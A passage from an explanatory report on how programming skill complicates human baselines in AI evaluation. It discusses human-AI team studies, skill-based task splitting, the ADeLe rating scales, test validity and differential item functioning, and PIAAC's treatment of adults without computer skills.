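The two sides also used different harnesses. The people worked in Claude Code, and the model worked alone in a harness that the researchers had built. This could matter, because Claude Opus 5 scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in the researchers' harness, with instructions in both to test and improve its work. Some of the people's small lead may therefore come from Claude Code, and two attempts per task are too few to settle the question.

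### Measuring people with and without an assistant

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), first called HAI-Eval, gives clearer evidence because it tested the same people with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The researchers recruited 45 computer science students and recent graduates. Each person attempted two programming tasks alone and two with Copilot, and had an hour for each task. The researchers varied the order and made sure that every task appeared equally often under both conditions.

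People working alone succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts (18.89%). With Copilot, they succeeded in 28 of 90 (31.11%). Their average time also fell from about 53 minutes to 47, counting each failed attempt as a full hour. The success rate rose most on the hardest tasks, from 6.7% to 23.3%.

Copilot alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 0.67%. When a researcher fixed only procedural failures and gave no hints about the solution, it solved 2.89%.

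The AI scored low largely because of how Luo and colleagues chose the tasks. They accepted a task template only if a standard model solved at most 5% of its versions and every other leading model they tried solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work so that people would do worse without help. The experiment therefore shows that people and an assistant can do better together than separately on tasks designed for that purpose. It doesn't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary programming.

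The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. A newer agent might solve many of these tasks alone. If so, the score of people working with that agent should rise too, even though the people would be no better at programming.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests of people and AI together should become a central part of evaluation. They would keep tests of AI systems on their own, which they think measure something different. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate made the person and AI perform worse as a team, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. A team's score therefore can't be worked out from the separate scores of the person and the AI.

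### Whether an assistant removes the gap in programming skill

Someone who can't program can ask an AI assistant in English how many whole numbers up to a million have digits that add up to 27, and the assistant can write and run the program. For a task that is easy to describe and routine to code, this should remove most of the gap between people who can program and people who can't.

It is less clear what happens when the assistant makes a mistake. A programmer may notice that the code skips a case, while a non-programmer may see only a plausible number. Neither AppSci-Bench nor CentaurEval can show how large this difference is. CentaurEval's participants were all proficient programmers who regularly used coding assistants, and AppSci-Bench compared its models with what Srivastava and colleagues call human applied scientists. A trial that gave some biology novices access to language models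 is more relevant, though it tested laboratory work rather than programming.

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let a be the chance that the assistant's first answer is right, c the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that the person spoils a right one. The chance that they succeed together is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Suppose an AI assistant is right 90% of the time. A programmer corrects 40% of its mistakes and spoils 1% of its right answers, while a non-programmer corrects 5% and spoils 2%. The programmer then succeeds on about 93% of tasks and the non-programmer on about 89%, a gap of four points. If the assistant is right 10% of the time, the same people succeed on about 46% and 14%, and the gap is 32 points. So an assistant makes up for a lack of programming skill mainly on tasks it could do by itself.

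That makes the result awkward to use as a human baseline. In the example with the good assistant, the non-programmer's 89% is almost the same as the assistant's own 90%. An evaluator who reported that this assistant had reached human level would mostly be comparing it with itself. If the evaluator tested a newer model instead, the comparison would mostly measure progress from one model to the next.

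The results are still useful if evaluators describe them accurately. Suppose people score 40% alone, an AI system scores 70% alone, and people using that system score 85%. The 40% is the usual human baseline, and the system scores well above it. The 85% is a team's score, and the 15 points between 70% and 85% show what people still add. A company deciding whether to keep staff on the job would want to know about those 15 points, and a test that banned assistants would not measure them.

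Such a team score also goes out of date quickly, because it changes whenever people switch to a better assistant. A baseline from people using Copilot in July 2025 may be much too low for people doing the same work in late 2026. Evaluators who allow assistants therefore need to report which model people used, when they used it, and how much of the work they gave it.

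## The case for splitting tasks by the skills they need

An evaluator can use different people as the baseline for different parts of a test. Ordinary adults can provide the baseline for tasks that anyone can attempt, and programmers for the coding tasks. The evaluator then reports the results for each type of task separately.

The main reason to split tasks by the skills they need is that a single total for a mixed test can be very misleading. Suppose half the tasks in a test require code, 5% of adults can program, and the average scores are as follows.

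| Invented scores | Non-coding tasks | Coding tasks | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-programmers | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Programmers | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Average adult | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| AI system | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Programmers and non-programmers both do better than the AI system on the non-coding tasks, and programmers also do better on the coding tasks. An evaluator could still truthfully report that the system beats the average adult by 0.60 to 0.37, but it is ahead overall only because 95% of adults score zero on the coding tasks, which make up half the test.

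As with the 100-task reasoning test described earlier, whether the AI system or the average adult scores higher depends on the share of coding tasks. If that share is w, the AI system's total is 0.65 − 0.10w and the average adult's is about 0.70 − 0.67w, so the AI system scores higher when w is above about 9%. The separate scores for coding and non-coding tasks don't depend on w.

### A study that gave different tasks to different novices

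In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) split their tasks by the skills each required. They work mostly at Scale AI, which supplies data for AI systems and evaluates them, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They studied how much language models help people with little biology experience do biology tasks on a computer. Some tasks were multiple-choice or written questions, and others required code.

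Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had Python experience and a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, did the coding tasks. Everyone could search the internet, but they could use language models in only some attempts.

The ten non-STEM participants had a within-subjects design, in which each person alternated between answering questions with and without language models. Someone unusually good at tests raises both averages, so differences between people largely cancel out. The programmers had a between-subjects design, in which each person worked either with language models or without them. This suits long tasks, because few people will do many tasks that take up to 5 or even 13 hours each. Zhang and colleagues assigned the programmers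 at random, which balances the two conditions on average, but in a small group one condition can still get stronger programmers by chance.

| Task set | Participants | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, Fragment task | Programmers | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | Programmers | 0.582 | 0.534 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 0.104 | 0.413 |
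| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 0.051 | 0.277 |

Language models made a very large difference on the Fragment task, where ABC-Bench's experts had averaged 0.33 without AI. The models made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, probably because everyone received the key paper and so had less to look up. On one of the other ABC-Bench tasks, participants scored zero in both conditions. Recruiting people who can program therefore doesn't guarantee an informative score, because a task can be too hard for them for other reasons.

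Zhang and colleagues also report that, across the whole study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure is actually a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. A reader could not tell from either number that the benefit was huge on one coding task and absent on another.

### Why the two groups can't be compared directly

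The programmers and the non-STEM participants did different tasks with different scoring rules, so their scores of 0.778 and 0.277 don't show that programmers get more out of language models than other people do. The Fragment task gives partial credit, whereas the main score on the Virology Capabilities Test depends on selecting exactly the right set of statements. The programmers had up to five hours for the Fragment task and earned $50 an hour, while the non-STEM participants had an hour and a half for each virology question and earned $28 an hour.

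The amount of data behind each average also differs. There were only a handful of coding tasks, but about 15 people attempted each one, so each condition probably had seven or eight people per task. The written test had 206 questions and only ten participants, who gave roughly 390 answers between them. Each question was answered by only one or two people.

The groups also didn't differ cleanly in programming skill. Two of the ten "non-STEM" participants had studied computing, and one of them was working toward a bachelor's degree in computer science. This hardly weakens the comparison between working with and without language models, because each person did both, but it makes the "non-STEM" label a poor guide to who could program.

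The groups would have been easier to compare if some of the programmers had also answered the written questions. The researchers could then have seen whether programmers do better at biology questions in general. The invented table above includes this kind of data, in the form of a score for programmers on the non-coding tasks.

It would be even more useful to give some of the coding tasks to people who can't program and let them use language models. Zhang and colleagues didn't do this, so the 0.778 applies only to people with Python experience. Their study can't show how far a language model makes up for a lack of that experience.

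### Rating each task on 18 scales

Dividing tasks into coding and non-coding is crude, because it puts a task that needs two lines of code in the same category as one that needs two thousand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a much finer method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates a task's demands on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the task is and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need.

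Each rating runs from 0, when the task doesn't require the ability, to 5 or above. A written rubric describes every level and gives examples. In one well-known psychology task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task might be rated 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with quantities.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check the rubrics, they asked five people to rate a sample of the questions. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 across the scales. The raters then worked out a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86.

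### From ratings to ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues then tested each AI system on the rated questions and estimated its ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. They calculated the system's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, much as METR's time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile.

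Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, got 62% of the roughly 3,800 natural-science questions right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the researchers had added many more copies of the level-5 questions, its percentage would have dropped below 40%. Its estimated ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. An ability profile therefore avoids the problem in the invented example, where the mix of tasks determined who won.

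Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a language model would get right. They trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the language model got right received a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

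| Questions to predict | Average AUROC with ADeLe ratings |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

This is good evidence that the ratings reflect at least part of what makes a task difficult. A rival method that trained a language model on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. ADeLe's predicted probabilities were also accurate, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

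Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The 88% figure closely resembles the first of these, but AUROC isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

The ratings can also show that a benchmark requires skills its designers didn't mean to test. In a 2026 article promoting the method, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are said to measure with what they do measure. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine benchmarks. The team also criticises METR's time horizon for relying on one dimension, similar to ADeLe's volume scale, and argues that including other dimensions would substantially improve predictions.

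### What ADeLe would need for programming

None of the 18 scales is for programming. The closest are logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, which covers computer science, mathematics and statistics. *ADeLe v1.0*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists 345 questions about computer science among its contents but no coding benchmark. A logic puzzle and a coding task could therefore get similar ratings on every scale, even though most adults can attempt only the puzzle.

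Evaluators could add a programming scale to ADeLe, since its developers invite others to extend the rubrics. Level 1 might be writing a spreadsheet formula, level 3 a short script and level 5 a complicated piece of software. Evaluators would also have to change how ADeLe estimates people's other abilities. Suppose a task is at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 3 for programming. ADeLe would use it to estimate logical reasoning, because no other demand is higher. A person with excellent logical reasoning who can't program would fail the task, which would lower their estimated logical reasoning.

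This matters less for language models, because nearly all of them can program. For people, evaluators should probably estimate logical reasoning only from tasks rated zero for programming demand. All the evidence for ADeLe's predictions comes from AI systems, and the most capable one in the original study was OpenAI's o1. Romero and colleagues used ADeLe's ratings for their world-population scale, but nobody has yet shown that ability profiles predict which tasks individual people can do.

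### A procedure for splitting a test

Most evaluators can deal with programming without 18 scales. They can begin by deciding whether each task requires programming, becomes easier with it, or doesn't use it. Educational testing has a precise definition of "requires". *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, a 2018 paper on statistical models of test results, describes a table with a row for each task and a column for each skill, where a 1 means that the task needs the skill and a 0 means that it doesn't. In the simplest model, called DINA, a person is capable of a task only if they have every skill marked with a 1 in its row.

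A small pilot study can check the evaluator's judgement. Programmers try the tasks with and without an interpreter, and non-programmers try them too. If no non-programmer can finish a task within the time limit, programming is probably required. For example, a calculation that takes ten minutes with code and three weeks by hand effectively requires code in a five-hour test.

Testing programmers with and without code, on different but equally hard tasks, separates the effect of code from other differences between programmers and non-programmers. Suppose programmers solve 80% of puzzles with an interpreter and 55% without one, while non-programmers solve 50%. Code then accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gap. The other 5 points must have another cause, such as programmers having more practice with puzzles.

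The evaluator then assigns people to tasks.

| Role of programming | People for the baseline | How to run the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Required | People who pass a short programming test | With an interpreter |
| Helpful | Programmers and non-programmers, reported separately | With and without an interpreter |
| Unnecessary | A broad sample of adults | Without an interpreter, or both ways |

A short programming test is better than asking about experience, because ABC-Bench's participants made programming errors despite having used Python for at least two years. Some of the programmers should also do tasks from the other two categories, so the evaluator can tell whether they differ from other adults in ways unrelated to programming.

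Each category gets its own human and AI scores, each with a margin of error. The evaluator can still combine the scores into a total, as long as the report gives each category's weight. Readers can then recalculate the total for the mix of tasks that matters to them.

The weights should have some justification beyond the number of tasks that were easy to collect. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) based theirs on a survey of 410 workers, who chose the five most important activities in their jobs from a list of 18 and ranked them, giving 5 points to the first and 1 to the fifth. Coding averaged 0.38 of the 15 points each worker gave out, or about 2.5%, the second-lowest of the 18 activities. Even among people in numerical, data and programming jobs, it received only about 4.5%.

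If coding counted for 2.5% of the invented test instead of half, the average adult would score 0.69 and the AI system 0.65, rather than 0.37 and 0.60. The workers' figure probably understates how often programming would be useful, because "problem solving" and "analysing data" were separate activities that can also involve code, but it is well below half.

### Tasks that combine several skills

Tasks can be split by the skills they need even if real work rarely divides into neat categories. The ABC-Bench task of programming a laboratory robot, for example, requires both programming and molecular biology, so it belongs in a category of its own.

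| Invented classification | Programming | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an error in a web page | 1 | 0 |
| Choose where pieces of DNA should overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Program a robot to assemble the DNA | 1 | 1 |

The number of possible skill combinations doubles with each added skill. Five skills allow 32 combinations and ten allow 1,024, far more than anyone could recruit people for. But an evaluator needs categories only for combinations that appear in the test, and only for skills rare enough to change the baseline much. Nearly every adult can read a short set of instructions, so a separate category for reading would add little.

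Testing the skills separately also helps explain results on the combined tasks. Suppose people trained in both subjects solve 90% of the biology tasks, 50% of the programming tasks and 20% of the tasks that need both. If failures in the two skills were independent, these people would solve about 45% of the combined tasks (0.90 × 0.50). A score of only 20% would suggest that the combined tasks are harder in some further way. Without the separate scores, an evaluator couldn't tell whether people struggled with biology, with code or with putting them together.

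Evaluators can also vary one part of a task. They could give some people a working program and ask only for the biological decisions, and give others the decisions and ask only for the program. *Agent psychometrics*, a 2026 paper on predicting which coding tasks AI agents can do, similarly recommends making altered versions of tasks to find out what makes them difficult.

The harder part of the objection is that skills can interact in different ways. Sometimes strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, and sometimes the weakest skill decides the outcome. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers both cases. Leaving out a constant, it is

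z = −(1/τ) log[(1/K) Σ e^(−τm)]

Here K is the number of skills the task needs, and m is the margin by which the test-taker's ability in each skill exceeds what the task demands. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). When τ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. When τ is very large, only the smallest margin counts.

Suppose a biologist's skills exceed a task's biology demands by 3 but fall short of its programming demands by 3. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the biologist has a 50% chance of success. If only the weakest skill counts, the chance is about 5%. Prunty and colleagues set τ, which controls how much strengths offset weaknesses, to 1, which gives a 9% chance.

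They chose this value because it worked well in a simulation that tested how accurately the method recovered the known abilities of 20 imaginary test-takers. They acknowledge that the simulation assumed the formula was true, so it can't show whether real tasks follow it. The weakest-skill rule seems more accurate for tasks that can't be done without code, since knowing biology doesn't make up for being unable to program. Some averaging is more plausible when code is helpful but not required.

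They also found it hard to separate skills that usually occur together. They began with 18 cognitive capabilities, dropped two because the AI raters disagreed about them, and merged the remaining 16 into eight. If every task that needs planning also needs working memory, a failure could come from a weakness in either. Programming should be easier to isolate, because many tasks need logic but no code. It is harder to test programming without also testing logic, since almost all coding tasks need it.

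### Disagreements about what a task needs

Whether a task needs programming often depends on how someone does it. The earlier question about numbers whose digits add up to 27 can be answered with code or combinatorics, so an evaluator who thinks only of code would wrongly label it as requiring programming.

*An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework*, another 2018 paper on this kind of table, points out that experts also make mistakes and disagree when they list the skills a task needs. Researchers have developed statistical methods that use people's answers to check doubtful entries. For instance, if many people who can't program solve a task that supposedly requires programming, that entry is probably wrong.

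Labels may be especially unreliable for long coding tasks. *Agent psychometrics* concludes that evaluators should measure the difficulty of such tasks differently from that of ordinary questions, whose wording alone often shows how hard they are. A one-sentence request to fix a bug may take five minutes or two days, depending on the existing code, so a rater who sees only the request has little basis for judging its difficulty.

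The ADeLe Team found, more generally, that the initial choice of skills doesn't matter very much as long as researchers test how well the resulting ratings predict performance and keep the most useful ones. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, since six of their scales predicted performance about as well as all of them did.

That is reassuring for prediction, but less so for choosing baseliners. Two sets of labels could predict an AI system's results equally well but differ on which tasks need programmers. If a task counts as logical reasoning in one set and programming in the other, its human baseline may come from completely different people depending on which set is used.

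A simpler safeguard is to calculate the results under more than one set of labels. If evaluators disagree about ten tasks out of 100, they can give those tasks to both groups and score them first as coding tasks and then as non-coding tasks. If the AI system trails programmers either way, the disagreement doesn't affect that conclusion. If its rank changes, the evaluators should say so, because the result depends on how they label a few tasks.

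### Small samples

Splitting a test leaves fewer baseliners for each part. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people, which is a lot for such a study, but the average for a coding task under one condition probably still came from only seven or eight people. With many subtypes, some differences will also look significant by chance. If an evaluator checks 20 subtypes at the usual 5% threshold, about one will appear to show a difference even if no real differences exist.

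The best solution is to recruit programmers deliberately rather than rely on a random sample. If 5% of adults can program, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten programmers. If programmers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the average for ten of them has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between programmers and the AI system on the invented coding tasks. Recruiting 100 programmers and 100 other adults reduces the standard error for programmers to 0.02.

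The evaluator can still calculate an average for all adults. Programmers would make up half the sample but only 5% of the population, so the evaluator would weight their average at 5% and the non-programmers' average at 95%. The estimate for all adults would be somewhat less precise, because the sample would include fewer non-programmers, but the same 200 people would now provide a useful baseline for each group.

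People also don't have to attempt every task. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each task based on how someone did on the previous ones, so they don't spend time on tasks that are much too easy or too hard. Testing companies have long used this method with people, and *Agent psychometrics* suggests using it to test new AI agents on a small subset of tasks. But it requires good estimates of difficulty, which are hardest to get for new tasks that few people have tried.

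Small samples are still a good reason to use few categories. A sample may be large enough for two or three programming categories but too small for 18 skills with several levels each. Combining everything into one total reduces the margin of error, but in the invented example it would only make a misleading comparison more precise.

### AI systems that use code on non-coding tasks

An AI system can use code on tasks that people do without it, as some systems did on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A "non-coding" label therefore describes only how people do a task.

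In the invented example, the system scores 0.65 on the non-coding tasks. If it had an interpreter during the test, it might have scored only 0.50 without one. The gap between the system and non-programmers would then be 0.20 when neither can run code, rather than 0.05. Both figures are useful, but they measure different things, and a reader can't tell from the label alone which one the evaluator has reported.

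Besides reporting both scores, evaluators can record when the system uses the interpreter. These records show how the system got its answers, so the label is needed mainly to choose the people for comparison. *Agent psychometrics* offers a related method for systems that only come with a harness. It uses results from various combinations of language models and harnesses to estimate how much each contributes. If a model does well only in a harness that includes an interpreter, the estimates should reflect that.

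None of these methods works if the developer hides the system's tools from outsiders.

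## Whether programming skill is part of what is being measured

The five approaches differ first on whether programming is part of the construct, the testing term for the ability a test is supposed to measure. If it is, people who can't program have less of that ability, and leaving them out of the baseline hides this. If it isn't, their low scores reveal little about the ability, and including them makes the AI system look better than it is.

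Whether programming skill is part of what a task measures depends on what the test is for. Suppose the task is to find the busiest hour in a log of 50,000 shop visits. Writing a short script is a normal part of data analysis, but in a test of reasoning, the need for a script stops some people from showing how well they reason. Google DeepMind's taxonomy lists coding abilities under several of its ten faculties, but that doesn't settle whether programming is part of what a particular task should measure.

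### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the standard account of this problem in his 1989 chapter *Validity*. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure (the construct), which Messick called construct underrepresentation. Scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

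Messick distinguished two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant difficulty makes a task too hard for some people, as when weak readers understand the science on a test but fail questions because the language is too complicated. Irrelevant easiness lets some people succeed without the ability being tested, for example because a question's wording gives away the answer.

A code interpreter can make a test harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the skill being measured. A reasoning task that requires a script is harder for people who can't program, while a memory task that lets people store a list and sort it with one command is easier for those who can. AI systems benefit from such shortcuts and are almost never held back by having to write code.

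Removing every task that involves code from a test of how well people solve problems with a computer would leave out much of what the test was supposed to measure.

The amount of irrelevant variance also depends on who takes the test. Suppose programming adds 30 points to a person's score on a reasoning test, and that scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 12, or a variance of 144. If a share p of the sample can program, programming adds a variance of

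p(1 − p) × 30²

The variance due to programming skill is about 51 (26% of the total) when 6% of people can program, and 225 (61%) when half can. It falls to zero if everyone can program or nobody can. Limiting the baseliners to programmers therefore removes this source of variance, but so would limiting them to non-programmers, and the AI system would compare very differently with each group.

### Equal ability, unequal chances

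Testing companies look for such problems by checking for differential item functioning (DIF). An item, meaning a single question or task, shows DIF if people from two groups who are equal in the construct have different chances of getting it right. In symbols, if θ is a person's level of the ability, there is DIF when

P(correct | θ, programmer) ≠ P(correct | θ, non-programmer)

Holding θ equal matters because a gap between the groups' averages doesn't show that an item is flawed. In this invented example, researchers first measure people's reasoning on tasks where nobody can use code, then give them two new tasks and a code interpreter.

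| Share who succeed | Programmers | Non-programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzle, strong reasoners | 80% | 80% |
| Logic puzzle, weak reasoners | 40% | 40% |
| Data task, strong reasoners | 90% | 50% |
| Data task, weak reasoners | 75% | 25% |

If 70% of the programmers and 40% of the non-programmers are strong reasoners, 68% of programmers and 56% of non-programmers solve the puzzle. The puzzle has no DIF, because people who reason equally well do equally well on it, and the 12-point gap reflects a real difference in reasoning. The data task has a lot of DIF. Programmers who reason poorly do better on it than non-programmers who reason well, so it ranks people's reasoning in the wrong order.

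Researchers usually express the size of DIF as an odds ratio. Among strong reasoners, the odds of success on the data task are 9 to 1 for programmers and 1 to 1 for non-programmers, a ratio of 9. Among weak reasoners, the odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, also a ratio of 9. ETS treats a ratio of about 1.9 as large.

A task can show differential item functioning (DIF) and still be fair. If the construct is "reasoning with the help of a computer", programmers have more of it, and the data task is measuring what it should. The statistics can show that programming skill affects the result, but someone has to decide whether that skill should be part of what the test measures.

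The method also needs a good measure of the construct. Testing companies often match people on their total score, which works if most of the test is sound. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks in a reasoning test need code, and a programmer and a non-programmer both score 20. The non-programmer must have solved all 20 of the code-free tasks, while the programmer may have solved only a few of them. An analyst who treated the two as equally able would conclude that the code-free tasks were unfair to programmers. Evaluators should therefore match people on their scores on tasks already known not to need code.

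### Computer skills in the Survey of Adult Skills

The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) is probably the largest attempt to deal with this problem in human testing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs it for people aged 16 to 65. The first cycle, which collected data between 2011 and 2018, tested literacy, numeracy and, in most countries, "problem solving in technology-rich environments".

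The problem-solving tasks used simulated email programs, websites and spreadsheets. In an easy task, people sorted replies to a party invitation into folders. In a harder one, they searched a spreadsheet of 200 entries for members of a bike club who met two conditions. The designers counted basic computer use as part of the skill being measured, but they wanted to know how well people solved problems with these tools, not how well they knew the software.

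The tasks differed in how much the tools mattered. People could solve Level 1 tasks without knowing about functions such as sorting. At Level 2 such functions made the work easier, and at Level 3 people needed them to make progress. Only about 6% of adults reached Level 3.

The survey also had a paper version for people who couldn't use a computer. According to the OECD's *The methodology of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, anyone who reported no computer experience took this version. Everyone else was supposed to take a short test of basic skills, such as using a mouse, typing, highlighting text, and dragging and dropping. People who failed the test also got the paper version, as did some people with computer experience who insisted on paper without trying the test.

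The paper version covered only literacy and numeracy, so nobody who took it received a problem-solving score. In the first group of countries, about 24% of adults took the paper version.

| Route through the survey | Share of adults | Average literacy | Average numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computer experience, so took paper version | 9.3% | 224 | 212 |
| Failed the basic computer test | 4.9% | 243 | 228 |
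| Chose paper | 10.2% | 262 | 248 |
| Took the test on a computer | about 76% | 281 | 280 |

People without computer skills had much lower literacy and numeracy, even though they took those tests on paper. They were also older and had less education. Leaving them out therefore removed the obstacle of computer use but also selected people who were better at other things. The average numeracy score was 280 for people who used the computer, compared with 269 for all adults. Limiting a baseline to programmers probably has a similar side effect.

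Japan shows the opposite pattern. The roughly 11% of Japanese adults who failed the basic computer test had an average literacy score of around 300, higher than the national average of 296. Inferring from their trouble with the computer that they read poorly would be a serious mistake.

Choosing to take the test on paper is also weak evidence that someone lacks computer skills. About 16% of the people who did so used computers frequently or almost every day. Following the survey's screening rules, the American Institutes for Research (2021) nevertheless counted US adults as "not digitally literate" if they were unwilling to take the test on a computer, so some people with that label may just have preferred paper.

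### How exclusion changed the comparisons

The share of adults who completed the problem-solving test ranged from 88% in Sweden to 50% in Poland. The average scores therefore covered most adults in Sweden but only half in Poland.

The Associated Press (2013) reported average scores ranging from 275 in Poland to 294 in Japan, with the United States at 277. Countries rank differently by the share of all adults who reached Level 2 or 3, counting people without a score as not having reached it. Sweden came first with 44%, while Japan's share was 35%, about the international average of 34%. The share was 31% in the United States and only 19% in Poland, although their average scores were almost the same.

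Among all adults, Sweden's lead over Poland is 25 percentage points. Dividing each country's figure by the share of adults who completed the test gives about 50% for Sweden and 38% for Poland, a lead of 12 points. Leaving out people who didn't take the test therefore removes about half of the gap.

The second way of counting is better here because the survey set out to measure problem solving with computers, and people who can't use a mouse can't do much of that. However, it assumes that everyone who chose paper would have fallen below Level 2, which is unlikely. If the OECD had wanted to measure problem solving in general, it should have given these people problems on paper instead of counting them as failures.

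Exclusion rates also differ between groups within a country. NCES's *Percentage of 25- to 65-year-olds who were not assessed* (2017), a table from the US education department's statistics agency, shows that 17.7% of American adults had no problem-solving score. The share was 62.2% among people who hadn't finished high school and 5.1% among those with a bachelor's degree or more.

Of the people in the less educated group who took the test, 5.6% reached Level 2 or 3. But most of the group never took it, so only about 2% of the whole group demonstrably reached that level. Among people with a degree, 54% of test-takers and 51% of the whole group did. Comparing an AI system only with test-takers would therefore somewhat overstate the skill of graduates, and overstate the skill of people who left school early by much more.

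### What the second cycle changed

For the 2023 survey, the OECD had everyone use a tablet and made it easier to use, instead of offering a paper version, according to *The methodology of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*. People could use a stylus, and the designers made the screen feel as much like paper as possible. A short tutorial taught people to use the tablet before the test began, and the test had no time limit.

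The survey no longer required people to pass a computer test, but they had to answer some easy literacy and numeracy questions. Those who failed took only a test of basic reading and number skills, and didn't attempt the problem-solving tasks. This happened to 4.8% of Americans, about 7% of people in Chile and Poland, and less than 1% in several other countries. The survey now screened for skills the tasks clearly required, rather than for familiarity with a laptop.

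The OECD also replaced the problem-solving construct with "adaptive problem solving". Its *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* warns that the two cycles' problem-solving results can't be compared because the constructs differ. Literacy and numeracy results remained comparable, partly because the OECD reused many questions and a trial supported the switch to tablets.

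AI evaluators can copy some of this. If baseliners have trouble with an unfamiliar interface, a short tutorial and some practice should help. But programming, unlike dragging and dropping, can't be taught in a few minutes.

### An experiment with typing

The survey couldn't show how much the computer itself changed people's scores, because people weren't assigned to paper or computer at random. Michael Russell and Walt Haney did use random assignment in a small study, *Testing Writing on Computers* (1997). Their subjects, American middle school students who were used to writing on computers, answered test questions either on a computer or by hand.

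The students' multiple-choice results were similar on computer and on paper. But on written answers, the students who used computers scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher. Russell and Haney put the success rates at 67% on computer and 30% on paper. Taking away the computers that students were used to therefore made them look like much worse writers.

Russell's follow-up, *Testing on Computers* (1999), also measured how fast students typed. In the language arts tests, using a computer moderately helped students whose typing speed was at least half a standard deviation above the mean and substantially hurt those at least that far below it. These effects roughly cancelled out, so using a computer made no clear difference to the average score.

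An evaluator who compared only the averages would have concluded that the computer didn't matter. The same could happen with an interpreter if it helps programmers and distracts everyone else. To detect this, evaluators need to measure tool skill separately and look at how the tool affects people at each skill level.

Practice can sometimes remove the problem. In *Examining the Relationship Between Computer Familiarity and Performance on Computer-Based Language Tasks* (1999), Carol Taylor, Irwin Kirsch and colleagues studied more than 1,000 people taking computer versions of questions from the TOEFL, an English test. Everyone first completed a tutorial. Among people with similar English ability, those unfamiliar with computers did about as well as those familiar with them. The tutorial may have been enough because clicking on an answer takes much less skill than typing an essay.

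### Performance and competence

Psychologists who compare people with infants or animals have a similar problem. They distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know a language well still make slips and lose track of long sentences.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence when they compare people with machines. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. This could mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at supported objects, as if surprised. They had the competence,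 but dropping toys hadn't given them a way to show it.

Sometimes the difference remains even when the test no longer requires the missing skill. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one with sign language instead. It learned some words but never mastered the grammar, and that failure is much better evidence of a real limit than a failure to speak.

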